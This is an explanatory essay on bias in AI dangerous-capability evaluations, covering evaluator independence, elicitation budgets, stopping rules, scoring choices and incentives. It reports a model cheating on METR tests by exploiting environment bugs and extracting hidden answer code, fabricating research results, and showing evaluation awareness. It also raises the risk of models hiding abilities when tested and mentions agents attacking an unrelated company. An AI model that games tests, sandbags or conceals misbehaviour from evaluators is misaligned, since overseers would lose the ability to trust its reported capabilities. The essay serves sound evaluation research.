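# Can AI developers' own evaluators judge dangerous capabilities without bias?

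## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what would make one independent?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models (the developers) run these tests on their own products, so many of the testers work for the company that hopes to release the model. The results affect whether a model goes on sale, who may use it and what protections come with it. Outsiders test models too, but they usually need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased one. Auditing, drug trials and aircraft certification have also had to deal with testers who depend on the party they test, but the methods for measuring AI capabilities are much newer.

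### What the tests look for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability. The first is biological and chemical. A model that helps to find cures may also make it easier to create and use a weapon. The second is cybersecurity, where the skills used to find and repair flaws can also be used to exploit them at scale. The third is AI self-improvement, the automation of AI research itself, which could bring stronger models before people can work out how to control them.

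Testers have several ways of measuring such abilities. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, describes four. In the cheapest, the model answers questions or performs tasks, and another AI model grades its responses against a rubric from human experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a longer task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Experts may also probe the model by hand. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The Institute warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, because they do not reflect how people use a model in practice.

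For example, in November 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published their first joint test of a model before release, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks rated below expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. It fell short of human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some instances once the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. Its performance relative to experts therefore depended partly on the tools it was given.

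### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. A safety framework is the published policy that contains these thresholds. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

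The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a two-stage process that internal teams carry out. They first assess whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, and according to The Decoder, it must secure a High system before deployment. The requirements vary by category. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology and chemistry calls for security controls and, when outsiders will use the model, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity probably also calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it widely in-house. The 2025 version of the framework did not specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical rating.

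Anthropic applied its equivalent in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's evaluators found Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, and that the company released the model under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3.

The AI Security Institute says that planning a cyber evaluation begins with a risk model, a written path from an ability to a harm, such as from coding skill to an attack on critical infrastructure. This path determines whom the testers must imitate. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and testers can copy them from recorded conversations. The tasks must also cover the whole path, because the Institute found that performance varies greatly between cyber domains, so a low score in one is weak evidence about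 the rest. Ideally, testers write down in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold, a practice the Institute said it was still working towards.

Testers then try to get the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, a step called elicitation. They score the runs and compare the results with a baseline, either human performance or an earlier model's. Quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers follow up with slower manual work, which can take several more weeks at the most intensive level.

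Test scores alone are rarely enough to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results "in addition to expert assessments", it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then named the model, Astra, and linked this preliminary evidence to stronger monitoring and containment during and after training. Deciding that a capability cannot be ruled out requires a judgement about how much doubt to tolerate, and a different team might have reached another conclusion from the same scores.

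The last step is the system card, which the developer writes to report its tests and safeguards to the public. Anthropic's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

### Who does the evaluating

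An in-house evaluator is an employee of the developer. An outside evaluator is anyone the developer does not employ, even if it pays them or gives them access, so the term includes contractors, charities and government institutes. A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that the developer chooses and pays. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside evaluators may check the developer's own tests, apply methods of their own choosing, or supply expertise and extra labour, and only the first two do much to test a developer's claims.

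Outside evaluation began on a small scale in early 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. The team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, which has since asked people not to call this work an audit. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that those findings would affect the release. It could not give GPT-4 further training and never had access to the final version. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that a reliable judgement would require both.

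Britain began building its government institute that November, and the United States followed with its own. Both relied on voluntary agreements with developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics whom California's governor had asked for advice, went further in June 2025. It recommended a policy of "trust but verify", with legal protection for third-party evaluators.

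METR publicly lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, evaluated Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download. An outsider can evaluate a closed model before its release only if the developer grants access.

In September 2026 the two leading American developers promised evaluators much wider access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He argued for slowing AI development because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic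 escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says the pledge included desks, badges, company laptops and the freedom to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. Six METR employees had set up at Anthropic by mid-October. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The bank comparison makes both companies' arrangements sound somewhat more independent than they are, because a bank does not choose its supervisor.

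### The ties that make an evaluator dependent

Independence means freedom from ties and controls through which the developer could influence what evaluators test, find or publish. There are at least seven such ties, and an evaluator can have some without having the others.

Employment is the most obvious way a developer can influence its own evaluators. It can promote, sideline or dismiss them, and those who own shares gain if a release goes well. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear can change what an in-house evaluator writes down,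 even if the company didn't intend it.

Contractors face similar pressure, because the developer pays them and they hope for future work. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do this job. Under Anthropic's own criteria, reported in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The fee alone may not make a firm of Accenture's size financially dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture could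 also lose the joint business.

Choosing the evaluator is a separate source of influence, because a developer that never interferes with an evaluator can still pick a lenient one. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints part of its board, the power to approve the choice of external reviewers for its risk reports. This gives management less control over the choice, though management still proposes the names. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and pick which employees the team may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

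Even a government can lack access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Evaluators who do have access may still need permission to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that some contracts bar them from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. At Anthropic, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio needs approval to publish, while METR does not and must accept only narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

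Personal loyalty is the hardest tie to detect. People who share an office for months make friends, and some evaluators have worked for the developers or would like to. Contracts don't list these ties, and disclosure forms will reveal only some of them.

| Evaluator | Free of | Bound by |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Most limits on access | Employment, often shares, permission to publish |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Employment by the developer | Payment, selection, other business |
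| SecureBio at Anthropic | Employment by the developer | Selection, approval to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Payment, veto over publication | Selection, access, redaction |
| UK AI Security Institute | Employment, payment | Access before release |

Donors fund METR, and it takes no payment for evaluations, but this financial independence does not give it full control over what it publishes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates. This work was separate from the embedded team's.

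### Bias, competence and accuracy

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its expected value minus the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

The expected value is the average result the evaluator would get by repeating the whole exercise many times. Random error is the scatter of single results around that average. Averaging more runs reduces random error but not bias, because bias shifts every run in the same direction.

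An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model's true success rate on a set of attack tasks is 45%, and the threshold is 42%. An outside evaluator with little time is right on average, but its results have a standard deviation of 10 points. An in-house team with better tools underestimates the rate by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 2 points. Mean squared error, a common measure of overall accuracy, is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation. It is 0 + 100 = 100 for the outsider and 25 + 4 = 29 for the in-house team, so the biased team is more accurate. But if the errors are normally distributed, that team will wrongly place the model below the threshold about 84% of the time, compared with about 38% for the outsider. The in-house estimate would be preferable if the true rate were far from any threshold.

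Nobody can observe a model's true capability directly, so bias is hard to prove. The AI Security Institute says it is an open question how fully testers can bring out a model's abilities, and that its own methods fall far short of what a determined attacker might achieve. Even an evaluator with no ties to the developer and no bad motive can get the estimate wrong. Testers who stop early tend to underestimate the model, and those who use the same tasks to elicit its abilities and to test them can overestimate it.

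Independence describes an evaluator's situation, competence describes its skill, and accuracy describes its estimates. Anthropic's criteria list expertise and independence as separate requirements. Government testers can misjudge what they find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that the American government's team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team built an attack that worked about half the time. This was a test of a product's security rather than of a dangerous capability, but the initial mistake was unrelated to anyone's ties.

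Insiders can be right. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions about the company's speed matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Insiders' conclusions may also be correct when their evidence is weak. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence. Anthropic's estimate of the risk may still have been correct, but readers outside the company had no good way to tell.

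## At which steps can an evaluator's dependence change the result?

Every step of an evaluation requires judgement, and usually more than one choice is defensible. An evaluator who depends on the developer may keep making the choices that suit the developer, which can shift the result even if no numbers are falsified. The table lists the steps in order, and its last column gives the record a reader would need to notice this.

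| Step | Lowers the estimate | Raises the estimate | Record a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of threat | Leaving out a harm the model is good at | Assuming an attacker with unlimited means | The written path from ability to harm |
| Threshold | Raising the line after the results are in | A line that ordinary software already crosses | Dated versions of the threshold |
| Tasks | Tasks that suit the model badly | Short, tidy tasks with clear answers | The task list and the reason for each choice |
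| Elicitation | Few attempts, no tools, early stopping | Hints that no attacker would have | A log of every setup and attempt |
| Scoring | Counting doubtful successes as failures | Counting shortcuts as successes | The scoring rule and sample transcripts |
| Human baseline | Comparison with the best experts | Comparison with rushed or unpractised people | Who took part, and under what conditions |
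| Interpretation | Treating doubt as safety | Treating doubt as danger | The result that would have changed the conclusion |
| Timing | An early version, or a few days of testing | A stronger version than the one on sale | The version tested, and the dates |
| Reporting | Omitting the worst results | Publishing only the worst results | A list of all tests run and all redactions |

### Threat, threshold and tasks

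The choice of threat determines much of the rest of the evaluation, including how much computing power the model gets. An evaluator worried about a lone amateur will give it a modest budget, and one worried about a hostile state will give it a large one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, consider both worth measuring. Results at high budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could achieve, and results at low budgets indicate what everyone else could. A developer can truthfully report a low score for the amateur without mentioning the hostile state.

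Safety frameworks describe thresholds in words, so someone has to decide what score counts as reaching one. Anyone who decides this after seeing the results can set the score above or below them. Outside evaluators don't always take part in this step. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so Anthropic still made that judgement itself.

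The mix of tasks in a test can affect the result as much as the model does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish real research tasks there on their own. They did so 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves finished models to users. A test made up mostly of monitoring would therefore give the same agents a success rate about three times as high as a test made up mostly of writing serving code. When METR (2026) updated its own test suite in January, it concluded that evaluators need to define the wider set of tasks on which they want to measure performance. Without that definition, a reader can't tell whether the task list is skewed, even after reading all of it.

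### Elicitation and the number of attempts

Take a model that succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the threshold is a 50% chance of at least one success, the model stays below it with 13 attempts (49%) and crosses it with 14 (51%). The same model can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how many attempts the evaluator budgets for.

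The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Twenty is fair when an attacker can retry easily and see at once what worked, as with many software exploits, but too generous for a laboratory procedure in which each failed attempt takes weeks. The average score alone also doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. A 5% average over 20 tasks may mean that the model has a 5% chance at each task, or that it always solves one task and never solves the others. Twenty attempts at each task would raise the expected score to 64% in the first case and leave it at 5% in the second.

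McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. Their main experiment gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, hard tests in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also used results from two sets of cyber tests that the institute had already run: 71 capture-the-flag tasks and one long simulated attack with 32 milestones. Models could use 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In the main experiment, a model could summarise its earlier work to keep going and submit up to 999 answers. In half of those runs, and in the cyber tests, the testers told the model whether it had succeeded.

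Larger budgets raised scores substantially on the cyber tests and several others, though some tests gained much less. Newer models made better use of the extra budget, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget can understate capability by more with each generation of models. A developer that keeps its settings unchanged from one model to the next, which looks like good practice, could therefore underestimate capability by a growing margin for years. The cyber evidence is less clean than the rest because it covers a different set of models outside the controlled experiment. Being told whether an answer is right may also be more help than some attackers would get. But the techniques were deliberately simple, and a determined attacker could probably do better.

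*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the same model scored 0.08% on a mathematics test with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the lower limit cut off almost every response before it reached an answer. A score of 0.08% is clearly not a real measurement, but the problem would be much harder to spot if the limit cut off a fifth of the answers.

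### Stopping when the result is welcome

An evaluator can report every run truthfully and still produce a biased estimate, if the results so far influence when the testing stops. Imagine a model that succeeds in half of its attempts, and evaluators who would like a low score. They make one attempt. If it fails, they stop. If it succeeds, they make a second attempt to be sure, and report the average of the two. They will report 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so their average report is

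(0.5 × 0%) + (0.25 × 50%) + (0.25 × 100%) = 37.5%

If a model's true success rate on a task is 50%, evaluators who want an alarming score and try again only after a failure would report 62.5% on average. If they committed in advance to making two attempts regardless of the first result, their reports would average 50%.

Real teams make many more attempts, which shrinks this effect. But stopping early also limits the search for better setups, and more attempts with the same setup only measure its success rate more precisely. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time with plain prompts, 38% with better prompts and 46% with the right tools as well, and the threshold is 42%. A team that reaches 38% after a reasonable effort may feel that it has done its job and stop there. If its first setup had given 46%, it would probably have looked for a mistake.

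A full log fixes the first problem. Across many such tests, total successes divided by total attempts approaches 50%, because the stopping rule changes how many attempts each test gets but not the odds of success on any one attempt. The log doesn't fix the second problem, because it can't include the setup that the team never tried. Knowing whether the score was still rising when the team stopped does help. This is one reason McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve of capability against computing power instead of a single number.

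### Scoring: METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 a choice about scoring moved one estimate by a factor of more than 20. The measure was METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in human working time. People first complete a set of software tasks, and the time they need gives each task a length. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

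P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half. A horizon of 11 hours therefore means that the model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person 11 hours. The model itself may need far less time.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than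 270 hours. Discarding them gave about 71 hours, with an interval whose upper end was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, and whose lower end was 13 hours.

METR called none of these figures robust. They depend on how well METR detects cheating and how it treats the attempts in which a model cheated, and METR believes that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks run to 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far outside the range that the suite can measure.

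Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with answers that it would not find in real work. In a cyber evaluation, though, breaking out of the task may be the ability that worries the evaluators. A developer free to choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could defend either 11 hours or 270. METR's choice is easier to trust because it was already METR's standard rule and because METR also published the results under the alternatives.

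METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the outside measurement had failed, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### Baselines, interpretation, timing and reporting

The time horizon measures tasks by how long people take to complete them, so the choice of people affects the result. If the people who set the baseline work slowly, the tasks look longer and the model looks more capable. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample drawn from its own peers. Tenfold gains in the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems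 and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Interpretation can change the result even when everyone accepts the same numbers. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR later estimated that the pace had about doubled in the year to October, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Adding only AI's share of the extra speed to the original pace gives 1.8 times, just below the threshold, while counting the whole speed-up gives about 2 times, which meets it. The top of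 METR's range is well above it. The October figures don't show that Anthropic was wrong in August, but they give an evaluator who prefers one answer a lot of room to reach it.

Short deadlines usually lower an estimate because they leave less time for elicitation. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of remote access and used five tasks. Evaluators may also test a version that the developer later improves. Britain's institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The institute would have missed this if it had tested only the earlier version. An outsider's estimate may also come too late to affect a release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that limited capacity can delay METR's measurements for some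 time after a release or make it skip a model.

The next step is deciding what to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn about developers who publish only the results of tests with safeguards switched on. These results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if a user got around the safeguards. What a developer chooses to emphasize also affects how its model looks. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI introduced the model with a record score on a test of command-line work, while acknowledging in the system card instances of cheating and of fabricated research results.

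Redaction does less damage when readers know about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the removed evidence, but they know roughly how much of the conclusion depends on it.

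### Stating the assumptions in advance

Most of these problems get easier if evaluators pre-register their choices, which means writing them down before seeing any results: the threat, the tasks, the budget, the scoring rule, when they will stop, and what result would change their minds. Pre-registration prevents a developer from weakening a strong test after an unwelcome score, though the developer can still plan a weak test from the start.

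STREAM, a reporting standard, would make such choices visible. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and began with benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report that follows STREAM explains which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It identifies the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods and the number of runs, and describes any people who served as a baseline. It also states what evidence would falsify its conclusions, whether the evaluators registered this beforehand, how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed. This last group of disclosures is probably the most useful for detecting pressure, because a developer can describe its test items in detail without revealing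 that its staff argued about what the results meant.

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show these to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) make a similar but more general proposal in *EvalCards*. They want a short standard summary that makes evaluations easier to find and reproduce, and makes it easier to hold someone accountable for them.

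STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could satisfy every item with a tiny token budget, although a careful reader would see the budget. The stronger objection is to fixing the plan itself, because new models do things that nobody planned for and the institute's results suggest that last year's budget may be too small for this year's model. Evaluators who stick to the plan could therefore underestimate what the model can do. A sensible compromise is to let them depart from the plan if they publish the planned result next to the revised one and explain the change. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come close to this. They look messy, but a reader learns far more from them than from the 11.3-hour figure alone.

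### Errors that independence does not cure

Some errors would remain even if every evaluator were fully independent. Saturation, for example, occurs when models score so close to a test's maximum that their scores no longer put an upper limit on what they can do. METR is financially independent, but its 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon still had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time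 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The tests may be flawed, and an independent evaluator who uses a flawed test will get results with the same flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published reviews of benchmarks in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it verified one benchmark, graded three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

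Even a sound test can measure something other than what people care about. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that topped its general index of capabilities. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. His evidence includes OpenAI's in-house figures, in which agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. That suggests a horizon of only a few hours, well below the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and agents differ and OpenAI's rates are estimates. Still, the outside evaluator's test produced a higher figure here than the developer's own data, and the messiness of real work seems a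 likelier explanation than anyone's ties to the developer.

The last problem is that models may behave differently when they are being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model can recognise a test, it might hide an ability or avoid misconduct only during the test, and in-house and outside evaluators would then all record the same misleading result. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't settle whether such a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour better, which would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

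## Which way do the incentives push, and can an interested party's report still inform?

A biased evaluator can understate or overstate a model's danger, depending on what the evaluator or its employer stands to gain. Developers want to sell their models, so they have reasons to make the models look safe. They also have reasons to make them look dangerous, because most dangerous abilities are also useful.

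### Reasons to understate and to overstate

The main reason to understate danger is that a high estimate can trigger expensive safeguards. These take staff and computing power, and filters that stop attackers also block some legitimate biologists. Safeguards can also delay a release while a rival wins the customers. Suppose a model would earn $300 million a month, the safeguards take two months to build, and the lost sales never come back. A result just above the threshold would then cost the company $600 million more in revenue than a result just below it. The pressure on the estimate is therefore greatest when the model is close to the threshold, where a small bias is also most likely to change the decision.

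On the other side, a developer that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, which can impress customers, investors and researchers it wants to hire. It may also persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that the developer can afford and its smaller rivals can't. Selling shares to the public creates incentives in both directions. Investors pay more for a company that seems far ahead and less for one whose next product is delayed by testing. But they may also sue if the company knew about a serious risk and left it out of the sale documents, which gives it a reason to disclose such risks.

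These incentives don't cancel out, because they affect different statements. The ideal model commercially is one that seems astonishing but falls just below the threshold. A developer could exaggerate a model's capabilities in its launch announcement and understate them in its threshold decision the same week.

| Party | Reasons to understate danger | Reasons to overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release date, revenue, cost of safeguards | Advertising, fundraising, rules that burden rivals |
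| In-house safety team | Careers, shares, colleagues waiting to release | Budget, influence, publishable findings |
| Contracted evaluator | Repeat business from the developer | Publicity, demand for further testing |
| Non-profit evaluator | Continued access to models | Donations, attention from the press and lawmakers |
| Government | Investment, a national lead in AI | Agency budgets, support for new powers |

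People can respond to these incentives in good faith. A safety researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may feel that an exaggerated warning does less harm than a missed one. An engineer who has spent a year on the product may find the reassuring evidence more convincing, and experiments on auditors suggest that people in that position often don't notice this bias. Parts of the same government may even have opposing incentives. A ministry that wants a developer to build data centres in the country would welcome a mild report, while the institute that does the testing has to justify its budget, and alarming findings could help it do so.

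Press attention mostly pushes evaluators towards alarming results. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht distinguishes capability results (what a model can do) from propensity results (what it is likely to do). A frightening capability makes nearly as good a headline if it appears in 1% of runs as in 50%, so evaluators get little public reward for working out how often it happens. Leicht thinks this encourages them to choose tests that might produce dramatic results.

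### Are alarming results a form of marketing?

Leicht wants evaluations as a basis for policy, which makes the essay's criticism of them more persuasive than the usual complaint about hype. OpenAI was claiming to be on track to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work. Evaluations that found worrying degrees of scheming and planning in its models helped it make that claim. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in system cards. Leicht thought they had done this very effectively, publicising results that were somewhat scary but not scary enough to hurt them.

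The critics' best evidence is that developers at the time usually released their models anyway after publishing these results. No jurisdiction then required a model to pass specific tests before release. Leicht argues that if the models were seriously dangerous, releasing them was a scandal and the evaluators should have objected far more loudly, but if the results only showed where the technology was heading, the drama was overblown. He believed the second, and warned that people would remember the exaggeration when a better-founded alarm came along.

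Developers are accused of seeking regulatory advantage because they can gain from a safety rule that costs them money, provided it costs their competitors more. Safety rules may require a testing team, written reports and outside reviewers, whatever the size of the company. If these fixed costs come to $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. A large developer that already does the testing would pay almost nothing extra if a law required it. Alarm about misuse also especially hurts rivals who let anyone download their models, since they can't monitor or withdraw a model afterwards.

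Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that campaign for evaluations, so these groups are in effect campaigning for their sister organisations' income. Dan Hendrycks, a leading figure in Californian AI safety, was involved both in drafting SB 1047, a state bill on severe AI risks, and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht says the people involved eventually fixed the conflict, though it had arguably already eroded a lot of political support.

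These arguments show that developers have a motive to overstate the risks, but that motive is weak evidence about what a model can do. A locksmith's advertisement can be accurate about burglaries even though it is meant to sell locks. Companies that call the risks small to avoid regulation also have money at stake, so anyone who dismisses interested parties on principle has to dismiss both sides.

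Reporting a dangerous capability also burdens a developer more than it did when Leicht wrote, because the findings about Claude Opus 4 and Astra came with stricter protections. A company that only wanted publicity could have boasted about its model's hacking skill without accepting those protections. Marketing is therefore a poor explanation of these threshold decisions, though it may still explain much of the language around them. This argument isn't conclusive, because a restricted release can make a product more desirable, and a developer may accept a modest restriction in exchange for the attention.

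The regulatory criticism is strong against licensing and reporting duties that apply to every company, but much weaker against rules that exempt small developers, because the large companies calling for those rules would bear most of the cost.

Outsiders could check both criticisms. Later outside tests should tend to find less ability than developers reported if alarm is mostly marketing, and more if commercial pressure mostly hides danger. The check would be easier if, as Leicht proposes, evaluations ended in a recommendation, somewhere between "don't release this at all" and "release this with no limitations", and stated whether the result concerns the present model or the likely abilities of later ones. People could later see who had raised false alarms. The recommendation need not come from the evaluators, who may be reluctant to go beyond measurement and decide how much risk is acceptable.

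### What "cannot rule out" means

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, some readers will call it hype and others evasion. Leicht describes a similar split over evaluation results in general, and names it after the drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck. When readers learn that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions, the worried ones focus on what it did, while sceptics focus on the conditions.

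The phrase is not evidence of bias in either direction, because it combines an estimate with a rule about how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, F the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and M the cost of leaving out safeguards that turn out to be necessary. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

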